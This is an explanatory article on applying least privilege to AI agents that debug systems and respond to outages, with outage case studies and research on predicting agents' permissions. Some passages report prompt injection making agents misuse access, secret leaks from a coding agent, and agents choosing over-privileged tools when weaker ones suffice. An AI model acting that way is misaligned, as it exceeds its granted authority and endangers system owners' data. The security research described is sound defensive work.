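# Debugging and incident response by AI agents under least privilege

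## Least privilege, debugging and incident response

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions the current task needs. It is hard to apply in debugging, the search for the fault behind a system's wrong behaviour, and in incident response, the diagnosis and repair of an outage or slowdown in a running service. Companies now give both kinds of work to AI agents, meaning AI models that choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, such as running commands or querying a database. Somebody has to decide what the agent may open and change, often before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

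### The principle in 1975 and in 2026

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which asked that every program and every user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can spread only as far as the permissions of the program that commits it. They also wanted to make misuse easier to investigate, because if few programs hold a given privilege, investigators have few to audit when somebody misuses it. Neither reason presupposes an attacker. This matters for agents because one that misreads a configuration file can delete the wrong database without any outside help.

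The tutorial pairs least privilege with the rule that access should be denied by default, and that the system should list what it permits rather than what it forbids. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work, so somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been denied, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed exceptions to their principles. They treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. They also warned that protection becomes much more complex when permissions must change while programs are running.

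Agents normally face that complication. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies least privilege to agents. Under its version, an agent should have the minimum capabilities that its current task and context require, and this scope adjusts as the task evolves. Any widening needs explicit authorisation, and the agent should not inherit broader permissions assigned at deployment. Unlike the 1975 wording, which takes "the job" as given, the 2026 wording allows for a job that changes partway through, as investigations tend to.

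### Permissions, credentials and roles

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading the logs of one service. Read access lets its holder inspect a resource, and write access lets its holder change it. An administrator makes an over-grant by giving a permission the task does not need, and an under-grant by withholding one it does need.

Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "Reader" or "Administrator", and assign the roles to accounts. A person or program proves its right to use an account with a credential: a password, a key or a short-lived token. Credentials differ in how much they prove. A static key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and it works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service receiving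 the key cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one.

Most existing accounts belong to people or services, and an agent isn't very much like either. A person's account is often broad because the person does many kinds of work and answers for it. A service account can be narrow because, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, it runs a stable program against resources that its owners chose beforehand. An agent turns a goal into a series of calls, choosing its tools as it goes and using the result of one call to shape the next. Yet the quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it an existing account, along with all of that account's permissions.

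Permissions also grow after deployment. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft described how this commonly happens. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only, then asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it intended because nobody wants to redesign the role. Microsoft also warned that access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository may look harmless individually, but together these permissions let an agent correlate data and take actions that no one approved as a whole.

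Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app's developer can settle its permissions at installation, because the app does a fixed set of things and anyone can analyse its code. An agent has no such fixed program, so its proper permissions depend on the task. In their example, an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track work on code, needs only to reach that issue and write in its comment box. A follow-up request to summarise the issue calls for different permissions. Both requests name the issue that the agent needs to reach, but a debugging request such as "Find out why checkout is failing" names only a symptom, and the cause may lie anywhere.

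### An outage in a shop with 40 services

A hypothetical online shop runs on 40 services, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Each service has its own logs, metrics, configuration and owners. To total an order, the checkout service calls pricing, pricing calls tax, and tax calls address lookup, which belongs to a distant team. At 14:02 an engineer on that team edits a configuration file in production, the live system customers use, and sets the limit on simultaneous connections to 20 instead of the correct 200. Requests start to queue, and by 14:05 about a third of customers cannot place an order.

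Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, studied how engineers at Google handled 20 real incidents. They divide the work into detection, triage, investigation, mitigation and resolution, and found that responders return to earlier stages as they learn new facts. At the shop, detection is an automatic alert at 14:09, when failed orders cross a threshold. The engineer on call then performs triage by working out how many customers are affected, whether the failure is spreading and who else needs to know.

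Investigation draws on telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes three forms:

- Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or processor load. The shop's metrics show errors in checkout and slow responses in pricing and tax, all from 14:05. The payment service, an obvious suspect, looks healthy.
- Logs are timestamped messages. The checkout log records that a call to pricing timed out, and the pricing log records the same about tax.
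- A trace follows a single request through every service it passes. The trace of one failed order shows that nearly all the delay arose in the last call, from tax to address lookup.

Every on-call engineer Chan and Cooper interviewed began with metrics and searched broadly for the broken component. They typically turned to logs and traces later, once they had a component to investigate. Habits differed somewhat by job, with engineers on a single product turning to logs earlier than reliability engineers, who often looked after many services.

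Responders can start mitigation, which means reducing the harm, before they know the cause. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, tells engineers in a major outage to divert traffic, shed load or switch off a subsystem before looking for the cause, and to preserve the evidence as they do so. At 14:20 the shop's engineer changes a setting in the tax service so that it uses a stored table of rates instead of calling address lookup. Orders go through again, with slightly less accurate tax.

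The trace has shown where the delay arises, but the root cause, the original fault behind the symptoms, is still unknown. Google recommends asking what touched the system last, because a working system tends to keep working until something changes, such as its configuration or its load. The engineer opens the change history of address lookup, finds the edit from 14:02 and restores the old value at 14:41. The whole job required read access to metrics across the shop, the logs of two services, some traces and the configuration history of a third service. It also required write access to two settings belonging to different teams.

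Google describes two ways to test a suspected cause: compare the system's state with the theory, or change the system in a controlled way and observe the result. The second requires write access before anyone is sure of the cause. Access rules can also make a test misleading. For example, a firewall may block an engineer who tries to reach a database from the wrong machine, leading the engineer to conclude that the database is down.

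An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had the same structure as the shop's. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change in database permissions at 11:05, part of an effort to make access control more fine-grained. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which pushed a configuration file for the bot-detection system past a limit of 200 entries in the software that routes traffic. That software crashed, and customers saw errors from 11:28. The company regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first some versions were correct, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well. The team was not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, two hours into the manual investigation.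 Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Symptoms can also appear long after their cause. When Microsoft 365 failed worldwide on 12 November 2026, the defect had been in its network gateways since an update in July, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). It surfaced only after a routine shift of traffic, while nearly 14% of the gateway servers' capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. An investigator who looked only at the previous day's changes would have found the traffic shift but missed the defect.

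### What broad access puts at risk

The price of an over-grant depends heavily on where the agent is working.

An agent debugging an unfamiliar codebase usually works on a copy of the source code, either on a developer's machine or in an isolated environment. Suppose the shop's owners give it the code of the tax service and a failing test. A bad edit does little harm, because version control keeps the earlier text and no customer's order runs through the copy. Google similarly says that reproducible test cases let engineers use riskier techniques outside production. The larger danger is that passwords stored in files, or the developer's own logins, could leak through a network connection. Christodorescu and colleagues classify attacks that leak secrets from Devin, a coding agent, as violations of least privilege.

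Unfamiliar infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases and access rules that programs run on. The shop might ask an agent why a nightly stock report has stopped arriving. This is not an emergency, but the agent often has no complete copy of the system to practise on. Broad read access can expose customer records as well as the settings the agent is looking for. Broad write access can let the agent change the access rules, and a small edit to those may affect distant parts of the system, as Cloudflare's did.

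Withholding access during a live outage can delay the fix. The Microsoft 365 failure kept Exchange Online, the company's email service, down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some operations in British hospitals were cancelled and cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Those losses indicate how expensive an hour's delay can be when a responder has to wait for a permission, although nobody has attributed them to missing permissions.

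Hasty write access can be just as damaging. In one incident that Chan and Cooper recount, an engineer tried to add capacity through a configuration change, misunderstood the tool and removed a server, which raised error rates elsewhere. During an outage in August 2026, GitHub moved traffic out of a failing data centre, but a bug in how client software retried failed requests flooded the second location too, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company has since started releasing most internal configuration changes in steps, with health checks and automatic rollback, which limits the damage from a mistaken change whoever makes it.

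The simplest way to apply least privilege in any of these settings is to pre-enumerate the permissions, which means listing them before the work begins. Alternatives, such as permissions that expire or requests for more access along the way, need more machinery and often more human attention. At the shop, a narrow list drawn up at 14:09 would have had to include the configuration history of address lookup, a service that nobody yet had reason to suspect. Can an agent debug unfamiliar systems and respond to incidents under narrow, pre-enumerated permissions?

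## The argument that diagnosis needs broad access

Engineers who doubt that narrow access is enough for diagnosis usually argue that an investigator cannot list in advance everything they will need to open. How far this objection holds depends on what "narrow" means, because people use the word for three different properties of a permission set.

### Three meanings of a narrow permission set

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, treat an agent's authority as a set of pairs, each joining an operation to a resource. Somebody who calls such a set narrow may mean that it is:

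- fixed in advance, so that an administrator settles the pairs before the work begins and nobody alters them until it ends;
- small, so that it holds few of the pairs that exist in the system;
- minimal for this run, so that it holds only the pairs that this particular piece of work needs.

Suppose the online shop gives its agent a role that can read everything in the company's cloud account. This set of permissions is fixed but not small, and no single investigation needs all of it. If the agent could only restart the payment service, the set could hardly be smaller. But it would still have been larger than the minimum during the address lookup failure, because payment was healthy and a restart would have achieved nothing. A third arrangement would be to let the agent read the configuration history of address lookup from 14:30 to 14:45 once the trace had led there, which would be a small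 and minimal permission but not one fixed in advance.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims for minimal permissions, but nobody can check whether a set of permissions was minimal until the run is over, and even then people may disagree. For example, the shop's engineer checked the payment service's metrics and found nothing wrong, which ruled out an obvious possible cause but played no part in the repair. An auditor who counts only the permissions that led to the cause would call access to those metrics an over-grant, but one who considers ruling out causes part of diagnosis would not.

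A list drawn up in advance is fixed by definition. The dispute is over whether a small one can still let the agent finish the job.

### The argument in five steps

The case against small, fixed lists runs as follows:

1. The cause of a failure may lie anywhere in the system.
2. Each finding decides what the investigator should look at next.
3. So nobody knows at the start which resources the investigation will need.
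4. A list fixed at the start must therefore cover every branch the investigation could take, or it risks blocking the right one.
5. So the agent either gets broad access or sometimes fails.

The developers of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for incident response, reached a similar view by trial and error. They began with one tool per action, each with its own guardrails, and had more than 100 tools within two weeks. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025), written by a member of the team, reports that the agent handled situations the engineers had encoded but was brittle in all others. The team then gave it two general tools, one that runs any Azure command and one that runs any command for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. The agent used these tools to diagnose a failed deployment that nobody had prepared it for. It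 found a quota error in the logs, looked up the subscription's limits and filed a support request to raise the quota.

A later post, *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), describes pre-written queries and pre-selected tools as a limit, because "the agent can only handle what engineers anticipated in advance". By then, the team had arranged source code, operating instructions, query schemas and notes from past investigations as files the agent could search. On novel incidents, the share of investigations that on-call engineers judged to have addressed the actual root cause rose from 45% to 75%.

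That improvement does not show the effect of permissions alone, because the agent gained a new way of working as well as new material. Broad tools also do not imply broad permissions. An agent with a command-line tool can type any command, but the permissions of the account it uses determine which commands succeed. The Azure team kept such a limit by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that it cannot see outside. Microsoft's experience is therefore good evidence that engineers cannot write out every query beforehand, but much weaker evidence that an agent must be able to reach every resource.

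The argument's conclusion is only that a fixed list of permissions sometimes fails, which could mean one incident in three or one in a thousand. The five steps don't establish how often it fails, and they don't cover cases where somebody adds permissions during the investigation.

### Where the causes of outages lie

Some data support the claim that a cause may lie anywhere. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) is a study of severe incidents in a large Microsoft service, based on postmortems, the reviews engineers write afterwards. Satarin (2023), in slides about the study, identifies the service as Microsoft Teams and gives the sample as 152 incidents. The right-hand column below illustrates where the evidence might lie at the shop.

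| Cause | Share of incidents | Likely evidence at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | Source code and its recent changes |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% | Health of a service that another team or company runs |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | Server and capacity metrics |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | Records of the release system |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | Configuration history |
| Database or network | 10.5% | Database logs and network settings |
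| Authentication failure | 4.6% | Login service, certificates and access rules |

No single kind of cause accounts for much more than a quarter of the incidents. An administrator who prepared an agent for only the four most common kinds would leave out 27.6% of the incidents, including those caused by configuration bugs such as the one at the shop. Source code alone would be a poor basis for diagnosis, since about 60% of the causes lay outside both code and configuration.

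Incidents at other companies have a similar range of causes. At Google, Chan and Cooper found six common issues behind the symptoms that on-call engineers respond to: capacity, code changes, configuration changes, dependencies, infrastructure and external traffic. They left out security and data-correctness problems, so the full range is somewhat wider. The 950 public incident reports in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, also include software bugs, configuration errors, failed dependencies and exhausted resources.

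Satarin notes that the researchers dropped about 35% of incidents from the Teams sample for lack of a complete postmortem, and that Microsoft already had tools that dealt with many types of incident proactively. The remaining incidents probably lean towards failures that nobody had foreseen, so the causes of everyday alerts may be more predictable than these figures suggest.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the percentages group causes by kind, not by location. Only seven kinds cover every incident in the sample, so an administrator can foresee that some service will one day have a bad configuration, but it is much harder to foresee which of the 40 services it will be.

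Large organisations make this harder because the knowledge needed to write a good list is scattered. In *Dear researchers*, an open letter, Hochstein (2026), a practising reliability engineer, writes that separate teams own separate services and nobody understands the whole system, yet incidents involve faulty behaviour that spans several services. He cites an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service sent requests that each contained 15,000 to 20,000 addresses, and every address opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections need. Writing the resulting flood of error messages to disk tied up more and more threads and memory until the operating system killed the program. An engineer looking at the crash would have seen a memory problem, although the requests that caused it came several steps earlier.

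### An unpredictable path through a known area

Investigations do branch as the argument assumes. One of Azure SRE Agent's own cases began with an alert that its language models were reusing less cached text than usual. According to sanchitmehta, the agent first found that part of the alert was false, because one model's requests were too short to be cached at all. But another model's cached share had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent compared that fall with the deployment history, then read the code and found a change that had reordered the prompts. It had no reason to open that change until it had checked the deployment history.

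Yet the agent used only metrics, deployment history and source code. An engineer could have named all three before the alert fired, even though the agent's exact steps were unpredictable.

Bisection, a search method described by Google, has the same property. An engineer splits a system in half, checks whether data crosses the boundary correctly, and repeats the check inside the half that seems faulty. If the shop's 40 services formed a single chain, six checks would be enough to find one broken service, because six halvings can separate up to 64 candidates. Nobody could predict which six connections the engineer would examine, but all of them would be among the 39 between neighbouring services, and an administrator could grant read access to those without knowing anything about the fault. Real services form a web and may fail in several places at once, so the example is simplified, but it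 shows why an investigation with many possible routes can still need only a limited set of permissions.

The kinds of query an agent needs may be predictable even when the service it must query is not. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests incident response on three applications with 11, 20 and 41 services. The agents' read-only tools expose seven kinds of information: alerts, metrics, logs, traces, the map of services, the state of Kubernetes and the deployed source code. The same seven are used for a catalogue of 700 faults. This favours fixed lists of query types, but the test's designers chose both the faults and the tools, and a company can't be sure that its list will cover its next failure.

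Sometimes the evidence lies outside the area altogether. Google describes investigating an application that had become nearly ten times slower on App Engine, its service for running customers' programs. The engineers ruled out extra traffic and recent changes. They suspected inefficient database queries until they saw that images, which did not come from the database, were slow too. Traces showed a gap of about 250 milliseconds before the application called any other service. The engineers had to stop there because Google's reliability team does not inspect or profile customers' code.

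They recommended a more powerful machine type, which made the application fast enough for its launch the following week. The application's own developers then added measurements to their code and eventually found that a security scanner had triggered an old bug, which created thousands of access-control entries. The application was checking all of them on every request.

This case counts against the claim that an investigator will sometimes fail without broad access. Google's team could not have found the cause with its own permissions, and nobody widened them. People who already had access to the code did that part of the work. The restriction slowed the work and required a stopgap, but the investigation as a whole succeeded.

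### What people know at the start

The third step of the argument, that nobody knows which resources an investigation will need, is most convincing when a failure is new, but many failures are not. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) draws on a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, where incidents with similar or identical root causes often recurred within a short period. After the first incident, a team could record which logs and settings revealed the cause and give the agent access to them next time.

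Copying the list from an earlier diagnosis works only if the team found the cause. Some incidents recurred because the first response did not resolve the root cause, and a list copied from an unsuccessful diagnosis would have the same gaps. There is also no earlier list to copy for the first outage of its kind, which may be when people most want help.

Azure SRE Agent's early results fit this division between familiar and novel failures. Before its redesign, the agent could investigate and mitigate roughly half of incidents on its own for many internal teams. But sanchitmehta reports that it did best on known failures for which engineers had written response plans, log queries and specialised helper agents, and that it had no starting point for new ones.

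A more defensible version of the claim is that people often know what kinds of information an investigation will need, and may know where it is likely to be, but seldom know exactly which information it will need. How much this weakens the case for broad access depends on how often access to those likely places is enough to diagnose the problem.

### Counting permissions at the shop

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each of the shop's 40 services has five readable sources (metrics, logs, traces, configuration history and source code), for a total of 200. Each investigation reads a different set of 12.

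The shop's administrator could grant access to a fixed list of the 30 resources that past incidents suggest are most useful. Suppose that in 20% of incidents, this list omits the source that reveals the cause. The administrator could instead grant access to all 200 resources, which would never block the agent, but 188 of the permissions, or 94%, would go unused in any one investigation.

The shop could also start with 30 permissions and grant 30 more when the agent runs out of leads. If the second grant is always enough, the agent holds 30 in 80% of incidents and 60 in the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36.

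| Arrangement | Average permissions held | Average left unused | Incidents where the cause is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 30 | 30 | At least 18 | 20% |
| Fixed list of 200 | 200 | 188 | None |
| 30, then 30 more if needed | 36 | 24 | None, if the second grant suffices |

The assumption that a second grant always suffices is optimistic. If a second grant failed in a quarter of the cases that needed one, 5% of all incidents would still be unsolved, and the shop might then open all 200 resources for those. The average would rise to 24 + 9 + 10 = 43 resources, still less than a quarter of the full set.

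The result depends much more on how causes are distributed. If they were spread evenly over the 200 resources, a list of 30 would contain the decisive one only 15% of the time, and a list of 60 would contain it 30% of the time. A small list therefore works only if causes cluster in places that somebody can identify. A cause "may lie anywhere" even when causes cluster heavily, but the argument for broad access is much stronger if the phrase means that every place is equally likely.

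Which permissions the agent has matters as well as how many. Thirty permissions could cover all five sources for six services, leaving the agent with no access to the other 34. Forty could cover the metrics of every service, which would often show where to look next even if the cause did not appear in them. The engineers Chan and Cooper interviewed tended to check metrics first, and a team that copied them would grant wide access to metrics and reserve the more detailed sources for later.

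Evidence can mislead, though, and a second grant based on it may then open the wrong 30 resources. During the Bluesky outage, an engineer saw network traffic being lost between a cloud provider and the company's data centre, and announced that a third party was at fault. Hochstein quotes his later apology, in which he said that the lost traffic was not the root cause. Tian and colleagues ran tests with about six faults active at once, and found that 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault. They made the faults overlap this heavily on purpose, but the same difficulty arises in any outage that spreads.

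Counting permissions also gives each one equal weight, although a log of customers' addresses is more sensitive than a graph of processor load. Surapani and colleagues would apply least privilege to the content of each request and the data it returns, for instance by removing sensitive fields before the agent sees them. An agent with 200 filtered sources could then see less private information than one with 30 unfiltered sources. They also want designers to measure false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside prevented attacks. The average of 36 doesn't include those drawbacks. If each second grant took ten minutes to obtain, the average delay over all incidents would be only two minutes, but customers would experience the full ten minutes in a fifth of outages.

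### Reading and changing

All five steps concern finding a cause, so at most they support broad read access. An uncertain diagnosis gives no general reason to let an agent change everything it may need to inspect. *Investigating Systems*, a chapter in an O'Reilly handbook on secure systems, warns that even read-only debugging access can be abused.

The Teams incidents suggest that responders often rely on a few kinds of change. They mitigated 22.4% of incidents by rolling back to an earlier version and 21.1% by changing infrastructure, for example by adding capacity or redirecting traffic. Satarin reports that nearly 80% of the incidents needed no code or configuration fix. Even when the cause was a configuration bug, responders rolled back in 47% of cases and corrected the configuration in only 21%. A company could therefore prepare permissions for rollback and scaling before an incident,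 but it would still have to decide which services they covered.

Some repairs are hard to plan in advance. Fixes that the researchers classed as ad hoc ended 11.8% of the Teams incidents. Bluesky's engineers got their service running before they had found the root cause. They made it choose local network addresses at random instead of always using the same one, which gave it many more ports. The engineer who described the fix called it "insane", and probably nobody would have thought to put it on a list of approved actions.

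Responders often mitigate an incident before they diagnose it, so a rule of reading first and writing later does not quite work either. Hochstein describes responders undoing a recent change because it coincided with the start of the trouble, which is much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. An agent that does the same needs some write access before it has a diagnosis. This supports allowing a few reversible actions, but it would be hard to justify general write access on the same grounds.

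### The same conflict in security forensics

The problem is more acute for forensics teams investigating break-ins. They reconstruct an attack from logs, configuration data and snapshots, which are copies of a disk at a particular moment. At first they often cannot tell which machines the intruder reached, but the company's security rules require them to have as little access as possible.

Hall (2026), in *Minimizing Permissions for Cloud Forensics*, describes three common trade-offs. Some companies accept limited data and may leave incidents unresolved. Some grant root access, meaning unrestricted control, during major incidents and risk a further compromise. Others ask their cloud engineers to fetch the data, which causes delays and misunderstandings. Unresolved incidents and root access are the two outcomes that the five-step argument predicts. Asking other people for the data resembles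 what happened on App Engine.

Hall's remedy combines four measures. The team works from a separate account, away from systems the intruder may control. It uses roles that give it only the permissions the investigation requires in other accounts. Its credentials are temporary, lasting 12 hours in one of his examples. Tags on individual resources determine which ones it may open. As with other lists, this works only if somebody has tagged the right server. Hall writes for Darktrace, a security vendor, and gives no figures for how often investigators find what they need under these restrictions.

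Amazon Web Services' *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* advises companies to set up responders' access before an incident, because doing so shortens the investigation and recovery. It lists using the root account as a mistake and recommends temporary credentials over long-lived ones. A company can therefore set up a role and its permissions in advance without anyone holding a live credential for it.

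Forensics is harder than ordinary outage work in some ways. Engineers can restore a service without knowing the cause, as Google's did when they moved the slow application to a bigger machine, but a forensics team is not finished until it establishes how far an intruder got. To examine a container, which is a packaged program, investigators often have to copy the disk or memory of the machine it runs on, along with whatever else is there. Containers may also exist only briefly and be gone before an analyst is available, so Hall favours automated tools that collect evidence immediately.

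### Human engineers and agents

Most of the argument applies equally to people. A human engineer also starts without knowing where a new fault is, and follows one finding to the next. Companies also gave people too much access long before they deployed agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions.

One reason for this excess may no longer apply. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for broad roles because nobody could reassign a person's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so the program that assigns the work can read the task and compute a set of permissions for it. In that respect, narrow access should be easier to arrange for an agent than for an engineer.

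Other differences make broad access riskier for agents. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent lacks the fear of an audit that helps restrain employees, so limits on it have to be technically enforceable. Malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can make it misuse its access. Agents also tend to use more power than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough. Developers may encourage this by giving agents broad credentials from the start, which Surapani and colleagues observe is tempting because agents are valued for their flexibility.

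Human approval is an imperfect check on requests for more access. Users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to figures that Parkinson and colleagues cite. This rate doesn't measure how many requests deserved approval, but it gives little reason to believe that people examine each one closely.

Agents have also had difficulty handing questions to somebody with the right access, an approach that worked for Google's engineers. Azure SRE Agent once consisted of more than 50 specialised agents. sanchitmehta reports that they almost always failed on problems that needed more than four handovers. Some agents gave up too early, and others pursued symptoms in their own area while the cause lay elsewhere. Human specialists know a little about their neighbours' work, which helps them recognise when a problem belongs to someone else. The Azure team replaced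 the specialised agents with a few generalists in 2025. More capable models may now hand over work better.

Broad access does not guarantee success either. Tian and colleagues tested agents that could read every kind of telemetry and the deployed code, and the best of ten methods scored only 41.3 out of 100. The agents often found the faults but almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. The faults overlapped and each turn lasted under two minutes, so the score is weak evidence of how agents would handle a single outage with more time. Still, an agent that fails with narrow permissions might also have failed with broad ones, and measuring how much the missing access mattered requires testing the same agent under both.

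## Predicting the needed permissions from a task description

The most direct reply to the five-step argument is to have a program read the task and work out the permissions before the agent starts. An administrator would then not need a single list that covers every job the agent might get. Researchers have tried this on office work, terminal commands and online payments, where the task description usually specifies what to do.

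### Three checks on every permission

Halil Burak Noyan, an independent researcher, tested one such system in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. An agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

- A role ceiling lists everything that a department's agents may ever hold, whatever the task.
- A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
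- A set of forbidden combinations removes permissions that are dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read the company database may not also send web requests, because it could leak what it read. Data analysts are exempt, since their work sometimes needs both.

The role ceiling is the same for every finance task. The classifier distinguishes between tasks, but an attacker may be able to mislead it by tampering with the description. The forbidden combinations are crude, but they don't depend on the description, so nobody can bypass them by changing it.

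The test data are 600 synthetic office tasks for a fictional company with six departments, taken from an earlier workshop paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. On a sample of 60, the labels agreed almost perfectly with human review after the disputed ones were adjudicated.

Noyan held back 100 tasks for testing and trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on the other 500. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, got only instructions and six examples. The baseline was a simple method based on word counts.

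| Classifier | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded one |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Which of the two language models did better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Noyan prefers a security gate that errs towards under-grants, since an attacker can't use a permission that was withheld. But during an outage, an under-grant leaves the agent stuck until someone helps it.

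Both models attach a confidence to each permission, and an administrator sets the confidence required to grant it. Noyan tried six settings, most of which required more confidence for riskier permissions. For Haiku, switching from the setting in the table to the most permissive one reduced the share of tasks with under-grants only from 11% to 10%, but more than doubled the risk-weighted amount of unneeded access.

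Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. The classifier had to under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the permissions. No setting met both conditions. Haiku 4.5 came closest on under-grants, at exactly 10%, but its precision there was 0.70. RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.94 at its strictest setting, where it under-granted on 27% of tasks. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may under-grant and over-grant less often.

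At the setting Noyan recommends, 58% of the over-grants were permissions to read the database, email or the internal wiki. Noyan argues that a better classifier would not help much, because "read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting it into several permissions might help. The under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no single rule would remove most of them.

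### What a reduction of 84.4% means

Noyan also measured how much the system reduces the "attack surface", meaning the access that a compromised agent could misuse. Each permission is weighted by risk. Four have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with every permission has an attack surface of 31 points. The score is the share of those points that the system withholds, averaged over the test tasks. Role ceilings alone withheld 27.9%, and adding RoBERTa-large as the classifier raised this to 84.4%.

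The score counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed. Suppose a task needs one permission of weight 3 and another of weight 2. The correct grant withholds 26 of the 31 points, or 84%. The score rises to 94% if the classifier also withholds the first permission, even though the agent then can't finish the task, and to 100% if it withholds every permission.

This affected the actual result only slightly. The classifier alone scored 84.2%, and the role ceilings added the last 0.2 points by removing permissions that two of the tasks needed. With both checks in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed, so Noyan advises reading the score together with the under-grant rate.

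The forbidden combinations added nothing on top of the classifier. When Noyan removed the classifier, the combinations reduced the weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair, but failed because the department's ceiling always contained both halves.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often a program allows tool calls an agent doesn't need and how often it blocks calls the agent does need. It tests each program on calls that the agent never attempted. One score is the share of unneeded calls that the program would allow, weighted by harm, and the other is the share of needed calls that it would allow. Two of the five programs tested allowed almost the same amount of unneeded access, but agents completed 37 percentage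 points more tasks under the one that allowed slightly less. A company can therefore sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other, if it finds a better method.

### How much a longer list helps

For a given method, predicting a longer list of permissions usually leaves out fewer that the task needs but includes more that it doesn't. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing permissions between cooperating agents, includes a program that compares a request with the descriptions of 1,217 tools and grants the closest matches, up to a limit. No request in the test needed more than three tools.

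| Limit on tools granted | Requests that got every tool they needed | Share of granted tools that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

Raising the limit from 3 to 10 tools gives another 23% of requests all the tools they need. Raising it from 10 to 60 does the same for only 6% more, and about 3% still lack a tool they need. Even the longest list includes only 3.3% of the tools in the catalogue that a request doesn't need. This supports the idea that a fixed list can cover most requests while excluding most unneeded tools, at least when the request describes the job.

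The researchers also tested the program on tools that were not in its training data, which is closer to the situation of an agent in an unfamiliar system. Compared with the results in the table, it covered fewer requests with a limit of 10 (83.5%) and slightly more with a limit of 20 (95.6%).

Lengthening or shortening the list of permissions works well only if a model mostly makes one kind of error, either granting too many permissions or too few. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* that models often make both. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 terminal tasks. A model sees the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy before any work begins, stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and test programs check whether the agent can still do the task under the policy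 and whether attacks succeed.

Frontier models often left out access that the task required while granting access that was sensitive or never used. More reasoning did not fix this. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of failure, with one reliably writing policies that were too broad and another writing policies that were too tight.

Yan and colleagues think the trouble comes from asking the model for the whole policy in a single answer, because it has to find everything the task needs while excluding everything else. They got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list all the access it expects to use, then check whether each entry is justified and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model tested. But the model has to foresee how the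 work will go, which is plausible for installing a program or converting a file and much less so for finding an unknown fault.

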